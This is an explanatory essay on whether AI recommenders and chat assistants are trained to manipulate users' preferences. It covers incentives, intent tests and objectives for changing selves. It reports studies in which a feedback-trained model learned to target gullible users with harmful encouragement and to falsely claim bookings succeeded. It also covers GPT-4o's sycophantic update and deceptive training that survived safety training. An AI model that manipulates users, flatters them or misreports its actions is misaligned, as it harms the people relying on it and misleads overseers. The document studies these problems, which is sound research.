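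A longer horizon doesn't remove clickbait entirely, because two real stories followed by clickbait earn 18. The paper's optimal policy also saves clickbait for the last step, when its later effects no longer count. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. The reader loses trust, which is closer to a changed belief than a changed preference, but a short horizon could hide the harm from a preference shift in the same way.

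A longer horizon also leaves time for slower forms of influence, such as addiction, so Carroll and colleagues conclude that no horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive for influence.

### Removing the gain from influence

Another approach keeps the long horizon but stops training from rewarding influence on preferences. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the environment "delicate" if it is vulnerable to deliberate influence and hard to specify a reward for. Political beliefs are one example. Designers may be unable to rank them, or may think it wrong to try, so they cannot reward the feed for producing the right ones.

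A path-specific effect is the part of an action's effect that follows chosen causal paths. Farquhar and colleagues train the system on the effect that does not pass through the delicate state, Z. Ordinary training scores an action a by U(a, Z_a), the reward when Z responds to that action. The path-specific objective instead uses U(a, Z_ā), where Z develops as it would have under a default action ā. The action can then no longer affect the reward through Z, which removes the system's incentive to change Z.

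One example of a path-specific objective involves a program that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the program can push them into a river. A standard program pushes them and earns 10. The path-specific objective scores each action as if the person were still on the path, so the program gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the program takes the short way. A feed trained like this would respond to a user's new interest but gain nothing by creating it.

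Unlike a penalty for departing from a baseline, a path-specific objective makes the system indifferent to the user's preferences, but it still needs a default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three possible defaults: a trusted policy, a rule for how preferences usually develop, or the user's preferences at the start. The proposal to reward predicted clicks uses the third.

Indifference makes users safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. The paper compares a stable state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but not through random fumbling. It hypothesizes that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already encounter influences from many directions.

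Their own simulation was not stable. It reused the news feed of Krueger and colleagues, in which users become more interested in whatever they see, and treated interests as delicate. Three versions of the path-specific objective reduced the drift in interests with little loss of accuracy. But interests also drifted when the recommendations were completely random, so that drift was purely a side effect. An accurate feed adds to this drift by repeatedly showing people the same topics, even if it gains nothing from changing their interests.

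### Why experiments cannot isolate the route

Farquhar and colleagues accept that experiments alone cannot identify these path-specific effects beyond one step, because a variable affects the reward both through a path the objective keeps and through one it removes.

Suppose a feed starts a session with a short video by default but can start with a long one instead. If a viewer finishes the video, the software learns from this and chooses better videos the next day, a route the company wants to keep. Finishing also increases her appetite for videos, which is the route the company wants to remove. For simplicity, suppose she clicks the next day only if the videos are better and her appetite has grown.

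The path-specific score for the long video is based on the software's record as it would be after the long video and the viewer's appetite as it would be after the short one. To calculate it, researchers need to know whether the same viewer would have finished both. Suppose half of viewers would finish the long video and half would finish the short one. The score is 50% if they are the same people, and zero if everyone who finishes one would have abandoned the other.

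A randomised experiment would produce identical data in both cases. Half of each group would finish the video, and those same viewers would click the next day. A larger sample would not tell the two cases apart. Showing each viewer both videos in turn would not help either, because the first could change her response to the second.

The problem does not arise within a single step, because the action affects the delicate state and the rest of the environment separately. Researchers can estimate each effect from its own experimental group and combine the estimates, as long as the diagram includes every common cause. Over several steps, they need further assumptions about how a person's responses to different actions are related. A programmer can write those assumptions into a simulated user, but a platform would have to make them about real users and could not fully check them by experiment.

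### What an incentive establishes

A system can influence users without an incentive to do so, as the random recommender shows, and it can also manipulate them without one. Carroll and colleagues point out that an untrained system could, with tiny probability, behave manipulatively by chance. A more realistic case is a language model that has learned manipulative phrases by imitating internet text.

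An incentive is also not sufficient for manipulation, since a system may never act on it. In *Instrumental Choices*, a 2026 benchmark, language-model agents rarely broke rules when doing so would have helped with a task. An incentive is therefore better treated as a warning about a design than as a definition of manipulation. The warning is useful because designers can act on it before release, and because Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn.

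### Which diagram fits a language model?

In 2023, Carroll and colleagues wrote that no work had applied causal influence diagrams to language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) have since used these diagrams in *MONA* to analyse a training method, which they also tried on language models. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action can raise later rewards, so the system has a control incentive over every later state. Their method rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's forecast of its future usefulness. They prove that this removes the incentive to control later states and rewards.

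If a user's preferences are part of those later states, a chat assistant trained this way would gain nothing by changing today what the user will approve of tomorrow. It could still gain by misleading the overseer about its current reply. Farquhar and colleagues say their method cannot prevent sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear. Like clickbait, sycophancy can be rewarded within a single step. The paper's experiments did not involve users' preferences, so this application to chat assistants remains theoretical.

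The result also depends on which arrows the modeler includes in the diagram. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes training on human ratings with a path from the reply, through surface features such as length and confident tone, to the reward model's estimate of what people prefer. Because no arrow runs from the reply to the person's preferences, the system in this diagram has an incentive to write longer and more confident replies but not to change what people want. Adding arrows from the reply to the rater's preferences and from those preferences to the rating would create an incentive to change them.

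Either diagram could be right, depending on the stage of training. When a company scores replies with a fixed reward model, nobody reads them before they are scored, so changing a reader cannot raise the score. But the reward model was trained on ratings from people who had read the replies. It may therefore predict the approval of someone the reply has already persuaded, the flaw Everitt and colleagues warn about in click predictions. And when a company retrains on reactions from real users, as OpenAI did with the thumbs-up button, changing those users can raise the score.

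Researchers might instead try to infer the diagram from a model's behaviour. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about systems that stay close to the best achievable reward when researchers change parts of their environment or hide information from them. For almost all diagrams that meet certain conditions, this behaviour determines an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that affect the reward. But researchers must know what the system is maximising to use this method, and that is disputed for language models. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that what counts as a system wanting something is open to negotiation, even after researchers agree on working definitions.

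Other recent work uses the diagrams for different purposes. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has a language-model agent draw a diagram of its task and consult it before acting. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. Neither addresses whether training gives a chat assistant an incentive to change what its users want. To answer that for a particular assistant, researchers would need its developer to disclose which reactions it trains on, how often it retrains, and whether the raters had already talked to the model.

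## Does the system change preferences because it gains?

A system may have an incentive to change what users want but never act on it. Definitions based on intent therefore cover only systems that change users' preferences because the system gains from the change. These definitions can apply to software without assuming it has a mind. In this sense, a system intends a result if the result explains its choice, meaning that it would have chosen differently if the result had been worthless or certain to happen anyway.

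### What counts as intending a result

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes an agent by its beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and a utility function that scores outcomes. The agent intends an action if it performs the action, could have done something else, and expects no alternative to be better. It intends to affect a variable if some alternative action would be at least as good if that variable were fixed at the value the chosen action gives it. It intends a particular value if, in addition, it considers that value possible and expects no other possible value to be better. A surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation therefore intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

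The answer depends on which alternatives the researcher includes. In one example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is having no job, but intends only to impress his girlfriend if the alternative is another job that pays the same and would please his parents. The choice of baseline also caused a lot of trouble for definitions of influence.

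*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) draws on criminal law to set four conditions for intent. The system must have had an alternative, must be able to observe or infer the result, must foresee that its action can cause the result, and must aim at it. The aim can be explicit or implicit, and an implicit aim requires only that some alternative seemed less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends the implicit version on the grounds that courts do the same when they cannot directly know what a defendant was thinking. Read literally, though, it is very broad. A patient who has a tooth pulled would count as intending the pain, because skipping the appointment would have avoided it, and a feed would count as intending almost any change in its users that it could predict.

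Ashton has a separate category, oblique intent, for side effects that are almost certain. A man who bombs a plane for the insurance money may not want the passengers dead, but he obliquely intends their deaths because they are almost certain if his plan works. A feed that foreseeably leaves nearly everyone with a craving for short videos could meet this condition even if it gained nothing from the craving. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) notes that such a definition doesn't require knowing the actor's utility function. Applying the definition still requires evidence of what the system predicted.

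Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) build on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. On their account, a system intends an outcome of its action if another action would become just as good once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the payout were certain anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended the payout. If the car were certain to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it.

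In symbols, let π be the policy the system follows, π′ an alternative, U the reward and Y a set of outcomes. The system intends Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y as it would be under π],

and if no smaller set of outcomes satisfies this. The requirement for the smallest set excludes side effects but allows for several reasons at once. A woman might give to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction, when no single one of these would be enough. The definition then fixes all three together.

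Ward and colleagues also restrict intent to circumstances in which the action makes a difference, which corrects a flaw in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition. Suppose viewers sometimes fall asleep with an app running, and this earns the recommender more than ordinary viewing does. Under the earlier definition, the recommender intends the viewing only when people fall asleep, because that is the best possible outcome, even though the recommender cannot make anyone fall asleep. Ward and colleagues' definition instead counts only the viewing that the recommender causes as intended.

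The condition for intent resembles the one for an instrumental control incentive in that it requires the same kind of causal path. But intent concerns why the system follows the policy it does, rather than what the best policies could gain, which is what an incentive concerns.

Intent alone doesn't distinguish manipulation from good service. Another recommender in the paper can keep people watching by matching their taste for comedy or drama, or by showing them addictive content. Both policies earn the full reward, and under both the recommender intends people to watch. A definition of preference manipulation should require an intention to change the preference itself, and probably a further condition, since a good maths program also intends to change its pupils.

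According to Carroll and colleagues, researchers broadly agree that deception involves intending to cause a belief that the deceiver takes to be false. A test for deception therefore needs evidence of both the system's intent and what it treats as true.

### Removing the payoff

The definitions lead to a shared test. If a system chooses an action for the sake of a result, that result makes the action better than the alternatives. Researchers can remove this advantage by making the result worthless or by guaranteeing it whatever the system does. A system that is good at pursuing reward should then switch to a different action. If it doesn't, it was not choosing the original action for the sake of that result.

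In an invented example, a shop's chat assistant earns points for customer ratings and a commission of 20 points for each expensive laptop it sells. When customers ask for a laptop for email, a plain answer earns an average rating of 6, and 10% of them then want and buy the expensive model. A pitch about what their colleagues will think earns an average rating of 5, but 40% then want and buy it.

| Setting | Plain answer | Pitch |
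|---|---|---|
| Commission paid | 6 + 2 = 8 | 5 + 8 = 13 |
| Commission removed | 6 | 5 |
| 40% of customers want and buy the expensive model whatever the assistant does | 6 + 8 = 14 | 5 + 8 = 13 |

When an assistant earns a commission on sales, a sales pitch serves it better than a plain answer. The plain answer becomes the better choice if the commission is removed or the sales are guaranteed whatever the assistant says. If the assistant switches to the plain answer in both cases, it was pitching to get the sales.

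This doesn't show that the assistant intended to change a preference. The pitch might have worked through a false belief, for instance that the cheap laptop cannot make video calls. To find out, researchers would have to hold the customer's desire for status at the level it reaches after the pitch. If the pitch worked by raising that desire, the plain answer would sell just as well and the assistant should drop the pitch. If it worked through the false belief, holding the desire fixed would change nothing and the assistant should keep using the pitch. Researchers therefore need to measure what the pitch changes before they can test whether the assistant intended that change.

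Ward and colleagues tried the "make it certain" version on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, in a few demonstrations. In one, a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 advised taking the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user medical help. In another demonstration, they told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but continued if the user said "apple".

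### What the test needs and how it misleads

Researchers need control over either the training or what the model believes. A developer could compare two copies of the sales assistant, one trained with the commission and one without. This shows how training with the commission changed the assistant, but it is expensive and outsiders cannot do it. Telling a finished assistant that the commission no longer applies is much cheaper, but it works only if the assistant takes in the information and its behaviour depends on it. If the shop removes the commission from its accounts without telling or retraining the assistant, the assistant will keep making the same pitch, whatever its reason for making it.

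A system can also keep a habit after the reward that formed it is gone. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went to the end of the level. By the behavioural test, it did not intend to get the coin, although the coin was the goal of the game. An agent trained with coins in many different places did change course. A sales assistant that earned commission in every training conversation could, like the first agent, keep pitching after the commission was removed. By the same test, it would not intend to earn commission, even though commission had led it to pitch, and customers would be no better off.

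Such habits can be hard to remove. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained language models to deceive, and the deceptive behaviour persisted after standard safety training.

The test can also wrongly attribute intent, because a change to the prompt can alter more than the payoff. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness.

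Ties and multiple motives cause further errors. If the pitch and the plain answer earned the same rating, the assistant would lose nothing by continuing to pitch without a commission. Ward and colleagues assume there are no such ties when they prove that the behavioural test matches their definition. If flattery raises both sales and ratings, removing the commission alone may not stop it. In principle, researchers should test every combination of outcomes, but Ward and colleagues concede that this is infeasible. A positive result is therefore more informative than a negative one, provided researchers changed only the payoff.

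### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studied what happens when training rewards a language model for pleasing its users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on them, and repeated the cycle.

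In the conversations, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, asked whether to try something risky, asked political questions, or wanted to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use and theft, agreed with extreme political opinions, and falsely told users that their bookings had succeeded.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that those users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while behaving properly with the rest. In this version, each user's profile hinted at whether they were gullible or independent. In a follow-up in which half the users were gameable, the only clue was their favourite colour, and the model learned to target people who liked red. In another, the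 opening messages were identical, so the model could distinguish the two groups only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

This contrast is close to a remove-the-payoff test, because only one group rewarded harmful encouragement. It is good evidence that the reward caused the behaviour, but weaker evidence that the finished model intended anything, because the model may have just learned to encourage people who like red. To separate these explanations, researchers could test the model with a user who likes red but has clearly said they will give encouragement a thumbs-down.

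In the therapy conversations, adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer relying on those tests would have been falsely reassured. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced harm, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to get good ratings by talking users out of making them.

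When Williams and colleagues let the trained therapist model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often expressed a willingness to manipulate the user for that supposed good. They consider this possible evidence of intent, but they are cautious because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answers.

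The study used simulated users, and Williams and colleagues accept that parts of it were unrealistic. They aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. They also did not measure preferences. The therapy users already had the urges that the model encouraged, and for users considering a risky step, the simulation recorded whether they chose to take it.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

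OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update is an example of a deployed model trained on feedback from real users. The company finished releasing it on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday the problem was clear enough that the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on giving too much weight to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Its launch process had not included a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable user trial. It has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when such trials look good.

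Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, which amounts to a claim about intent that OpenAI's account doesn't establish. OpenAI reversed every change at once when it restored the old version, including changes to memory and to how recent the training data was, so the reversal could not isolate the effect of the ratings. Only OpenAI could have run a proper test, which would have repeated the update without the ratings and compared the two models.

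### Is carelessness enough?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for an intention to manipulate. According to Carroll and colleagues, Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how they achieve it. The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, defines manipulation as careless influence. He also rejects the view that manipulation must be hidden, giving the example of a man who openly plies a recovering alcoholic colleague with drink so that she will lose a promotion.

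Klenk later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference", because many manipulators plan with great care but are indifferent to whether they reveal good reasons to the other person. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he gives the example of people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. They choose what to share without regard to whether it is true, though they aren't trying to make anyone believe a falsehood. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes a similar idea from Claudia Mills, that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers" and will use a bad one if it works.

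This view suits software because it doesn't depend on what the software is trying to achieve. The sales assistant that keeps pitching out of habit would not meet the test for intent, but it would still be careless, because it pitches without regard to what the customer has reason to buy.

Researchers could measure carelessness by changing the reasons while keeping the payoff the same. For a customer who travels, they might give the sales assistant two arguments that sell equally well, one about battery life and one about impressing colleagues, and see whether it favours the relevant one. They could also show a chat assistant the same business plan with sound figures and with figures that don't add up. If it praises both equally, it is not responding to the reasons. Neither test requires retraining, although someone has to judge which reasons are good. Researchers with access to the training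 rewards could also check whether they depend on the quality of the reasons. In the simulated therapy sessions, they did only if the simulated user happened to care, whereas OpenAI's rewards for GPT-4o included correctness.

The view's main weakness is that it is too broad. A music app that picks songs by tempo gives its listeners no reasons, and few people would call it manipulative for that. Carelessness is a more convincing test when people rely on a system for advice, as they do with a chatbot therapist, because they can reasonably expect it to give them good reasons.

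## Would the user accept the change, and which version of the user decides?

Another way to judge a preference shift is to ask the person whether they endorse it, and to call it manipulative if they don't. But the shift may also have changed their answer. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Because its training rewards her future satisfaction, the assistant learns that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly all the time and is truly satisfied, though the Alice who gave the instruction would be horrified.

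### When a person's selves disagree

In the DR-MDP, the decision model in which a person's evaluations can change, each state of mind θ scores events in its own way. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every state of mind the person could reach. In symbols, no single policy π maximises

E_π[Σ_t R_θ(e_t)]

for every θ, where e_t is what happens at step t. Bob's situation is ambiguous. Before his conversion, he wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist. After it, he wants the system always to show them, even if he later loses interest.

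Designers training a system in such a situation must decide which version of Bob does the scoring. Showing him conspiracy theories three times gives a total score of +100 if he scores each step as he experiences it, +300 if the converted Bob scores every step, and −300 if the original Bob does.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight training objectives, which differ in whose scores they use. The table shows the best policy under each objective for Bob, starting from his original state of mind, and for Derek, a would-be poet. Unless stated otherwise, the system plans several steps ahead.

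| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The current self at each step | Convert him | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The current self, for the next step only | Do nothing | Encourage poetry |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Convert him | Encourage poetry, then stop at the last step |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Do nothing | Encourage poetry |
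| Natural shifts reward | The selves he would have had without the system | Do nothing | Encourage poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The current self, with no influence allowed | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every self he could become | Do nothing | Do nothing |

### The current self and the final self

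Real-time reward is the sum Σ_t R_θt(e_t), where θt is the person's state of mind at step t. It seems fair because the self who lives through each moment judges it, but it treats scores from different selves as comparable. A system can therefore raise the sum by moving the person into a state of mind in which they score everything higher.

Carroll and colleagues show that maximizing total reward can favor influencing a person even when the person's original and influenced selves agree on which action is better. In their example, the original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the influenced self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction, so the situation is not normatively ambiguous. But when the person's current self scores each step, three steps of inaction earn 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while influencing the person twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

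Myopic reward removes the gain from later steps, but designers can't always tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the whole viewing session would last. Carroll and colleagues argue that such a system will converge on the best long-term policy if its predictions are accurate enough and the company repeatedly retrains it on its own results.

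Final reward is the sum Σ_t R_θH(e_t), where θH is the person's state of mind at the end. Its appeal is that people often understand their lives better in hindsight. But this objective favours converting Bob even if the system plans only one step ahead, because the converted Bob approves of the step that converted him. According to Carroll and colleagues, the standard way of training chat assistants resembles this objective, because raters judge each reply after reading it.

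### Derek, whose initial wishes undo themselves

Initial reward is the sum Σ_t R_θ0(e_t), where θ0 is the person's state of mind at the start. A system that ignores all later changes in what the person wants might seem to have no reason to cause them.

Serving a person's initial preferences protects them only if satisfying those preferences doesn't change them. Derek, for example, wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he did become a poet, he would come to dislike the life. A system that serves his initial preferences encourages him because he values being a poet so highly, and it continues even after this turns him into someone who scores each further step as a poet at −10.

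Final reward also gives a strange result for Derek, because the answer can depend on when he is asked. The best policy encourages him until the last step and then stops, which returns him to his ambitious state of mind. The Derek who admires poets then judges the whole period, instead of the Derek who disliked being one.

A system that optimizes initial reward can also lock in a user's existing preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its optimal policy is to keep him that way, and to convert him back if he changes his mind. Retraining may not help, because Bob will ask for the same thing again if he is still a conspiracy theorist.

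### The natural self and the ideal self

Natural shifts reward tries to avoid lock-in by scoring each step with the preferences the person would probably have had by then without the system:

Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) R_θ(e_t),

where π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. A teenager's feed would then answer to the adult she was going to become anyway. This doesn't help Derek, who would have remained ambitious without the system, so his natural selves all vote for poetry.

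Constrained real-time reward goes further and allows only policies that do not change how the person's preferences would naturally develop. This rules out manipulation, but also a maths program that leads a pupil to enjoy maths.

Under privileged reward, the designers choose one version of the user as the authority. Carroll and colleagues include in this category the proposal to serve what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody can reach that state of mind, so designers have to guess what someone in it would want, and the guess depends on contested values.

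Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, illustrates this problem with someone who pays £140 a month into a pension and could pay £200, but prefers to spend the £60 now because they care much less about their distant future. Their ideal self would pay more if caring less about the future is a reasoning error, but would still pay £140 if it is simply what they value. Economists and philosophers disagree about which it is. Franklin and colleagues add that not everyone thinks people are most themselves when they reflect calmly and with full information. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the emotional parts of their lives.

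### Giving every self a veto

The remaining objective doesn't choose between selves. Carroll and colleagues call a policy π unambiguously desirable (UD) if every self would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total score according to θ. ParetoUD then picks a UD policy that no other UD policy improves on for one self without making it worse for another. Unlike real-time reward, this never requires comparing one self's score with another's.

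The rule works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they entered, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But all of Taylor's selves agree that staying stuck is worst, so the rule lets the system encourage either career.

For Bob, the rule allows only inaction, because his original self would rate showing him any conspiracy theory as worse than doing nothing. Most real cases are more like Bob's than Taylor's, because a single dissenting self is enough to block a policy, even if that self is neither likely nor admirable. Θ includes every state of mind that some policy could produce, even a policy nobody would use. A gambler might ask for a program that blocks betting sites, but if one of his possible selves craves a bet and would rather not have the program, the program fails the test.

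Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is very cautious, and suggest that designers should reconsider whether to build a system that has no unambiguously good actions available.

No other formula is likely to solve the problem, because the DR-MDP leaves out some of the facts that matter. Diana, the tired user in the personal-trainer version of Bob's story, doesn't want a nudge to exercise but is glad of it once she has energy. If it is right to nudge Diana and wrong to convert Bob, any rule that uses only the scores and the effects of each action will give the wrong answer in one case, because the two cases are mathematically identical.

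### Asking people what they want to want

In a DR-MDP, a person scores events in the world but cannot directly score a move from one state of mind to another, so the model leaves out what people think about the change itself. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest letting people score such moves.

A practical alternative is to ask people about their meta-preferences. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* distinguishes three things they might say. They might enjoy a film but wish they didn't, which makes it a guilty pleasure. They might want their tastes to change, like one of the paper's two authors, who dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. They might also care how their tastes change, and be happy to learn to like mushrooms by cooking them but not through hidden advertising. The first answer doesn't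 imply the second, since someone with a guilty pleasure may not want to lose it.

On this account, a recommender can wrong people by changing their preferences against their wishes or by keeping them from a change they want. Baseline definitions cover only the first wrong, because by their standard a feed that keeps someone exactly as he would have been has no influence on him.

The paper proposes that a recommender should ask for consent before showing something that would change a user's preferences. It compares this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content, though not about its effects. A recommender could also show users what it has inferred about them. If it has inferred that a user loves 1970s musicals, she can tell it that what she watched last week was an exception.

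To ask for consent, the platform must predict how each item will change the user, a difficult forecast that baseline measures also require. A single video rarely changes anyone much, and few people would answer a question before every video. The platform could more realistically ask users occasionally about directions of change, such as whether they would like to become more interested in politics.

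The paper concedes that a recommender could change a user's meta-preferences first and then get real consent. This problem is more serious if meta-preferences are easy to change. The paper considers them more stable than ordinary preferences, since passing a burger restaurant may make someone want a burger but won't stop them wanting to be healthy. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, points out that the two often change together when a person goes through a major change. Someone who prefers to be childless may also prefer being a person who wants that. After adopting a child, they may prefer being a parent and also prefer being a person who wants to be one.

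Both observations can be true. If they are, meta-preferences are a good check on cravings and passing tastes but a poor one on conversions like Bob's, which also change what he wants to want.

Franklin and colleagues note that a weak meta-preference, or wish to have different tastes, should not automatically override a strong taste. For example, a woman who loves comedies but vaguely feels she ought to prefer documentaries may still be right to watch a comedy.

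### Approval afterwards, and how a manipulator gets it

Kanwal and Tran propose a constraint called reflective endorsement. They write τ for everything that happens up to time T, including changes in the person, and θ_T for the person's preferences at T. A system complies if

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl,

where D_refl measures the person's dissatisfaction with τ, looking back from T, and ε_refl is the most dissatisfaction allowed. Dissatisfaction is high if the person can see a readily available alternative that they would have preferred. The constraint is meant to allow for experiences that are unpleasant at the time but that people later value, such as a hard course of study.

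A successful manipulator passes this test. The converted Bob approves of his conversion, so D_refl is low. If the system had only half convinced him, he might have resented the attempt, and D_refl would have been high. The constraint therefore penalises failed manipulation more than successful manipulation, and a system trained to satisfy it could do so by manipulating users until they approve of the change.

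Kanwal and Tran combine it with other constraints, some of which would help Bob. "Epistemic integrity" forbids a system from increasing, on average, the factual errors in beliefs that affect a person's preferences, so it would rule out converting Bob with false theories. Their limit on total influence might also stop the conversion. But a gradual change of taste that involves no false beliefs could satisfy both constraints. Another constraint, "inner coherence", limits conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper values, but a system that changes the wants and values together would satisfy it too.

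The same weakness affects a well-known test for nudges. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a government's nudge is legitimate if the people it affects would, with full information and clear reasoning, judge afterwards that it made them better off. Pettigrew considers a government that nudges a contentedly childless man into adopting. He comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes the test, even though it served a goal he didn't have at the time.

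Expecting to be glad of a choice later can be a bad reason to make it, even without manipulation. Pettigrew retells an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, in which Deborah can conceive now, while she has a virus that will very probably give her child an aggressive cancer at around forty, or wait three months and avoid the risk. She should wait, even though if she conceives now she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait.

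### Can the selves share the decision?

One fix is to ask people both before and after the nudge whether they accept it. The childless man would have refused beforehand, so the nudge would fail this test. Pettigrew argues that even this test gives wrong answers in some cases where a decision changes someone's values.

His own approach treats a person as a group of successive selves who share their decisions. The value of an outcome is a weighted average of the scores that past, present and future selves give it, counting only the future selves who would exist if that outcome came about. As Carroll and colleagues describe it, his test for nudges builds on this approach. The person must still approve both before and after the nudge, but each time they answer with some weight on what their other selves want.

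For Bob, the result depends heavily on the weights. If the selves before his conversion have a combined weight of w, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 200w, and doing nothing scores 0. Converting him therefore scores higher whenever w is below one half. If Bob lives to 80 and every year counts equally, converting him at 20 gives w = ¼ and a score of +50, while converting him at 60 gives w = ¾ and a score of −50. It would be odd if converting him were acceptable only because he was young.

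Pettigrew leaves the choice of weights open, and he designed the method for people making their own decisions. A system that gains from a particular answer raises a different problem, because it can create future selves who favor that answer. Any weight given to those selves has to depend on how they came about, which is what the test was meant to determine.

The poet example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who doubted that anyone can judge a life from outside time, since people make every judgement at a particular moment. Carroll and colleagues connect initial reward with Parfit's "present-aim theory", on which people should act on their current aims and give no special weight to future ones. Parfit contrasted this with the "self-interest theory", on which people should do what is best for them in the long run, even against their current desires. On the present-aim theory, Alice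 has good reason to bind her later self when she gives the instruction, but the later Alice has equally good reason to cancel the instruction, because she has present aims of her own.

Pettigrew objects to a related rule, which would make people stick to whichever plan they once liked best. Under that rule, someone whose plan covered their whole life could never rationally form new preferences and act on them. An earlier self therefore shouldn't have unlimited authority over a later one, but that doesn't entitle a system to change someone who would have refused.

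### A before-and-after test

In a better test, researchers would ask the person for consent before the change and for approval afterwards, and would also consult comparable people whom the system has not influenced. Ideally, they would choose this comparison group at random before anyone used the system. They would tell the group what the change was and how it came about, and ask whether its members would accept it for themselves. The table gives plausible answers for five cases.

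| Change | Consent before | Approval after | Approval by unexposed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist | No | Yes | No |
| Derek becomes a poet | Yes | No | Yes |
| A man logs on for five minutes, then wants to stay for thirty | No | No | No |
| A feed makes a woman want to care about status, then offers to help | Yes | Yes | No |
| A man asks for help to enjoy mushrooms, and comes to like them | Yes | Yes | Yes |

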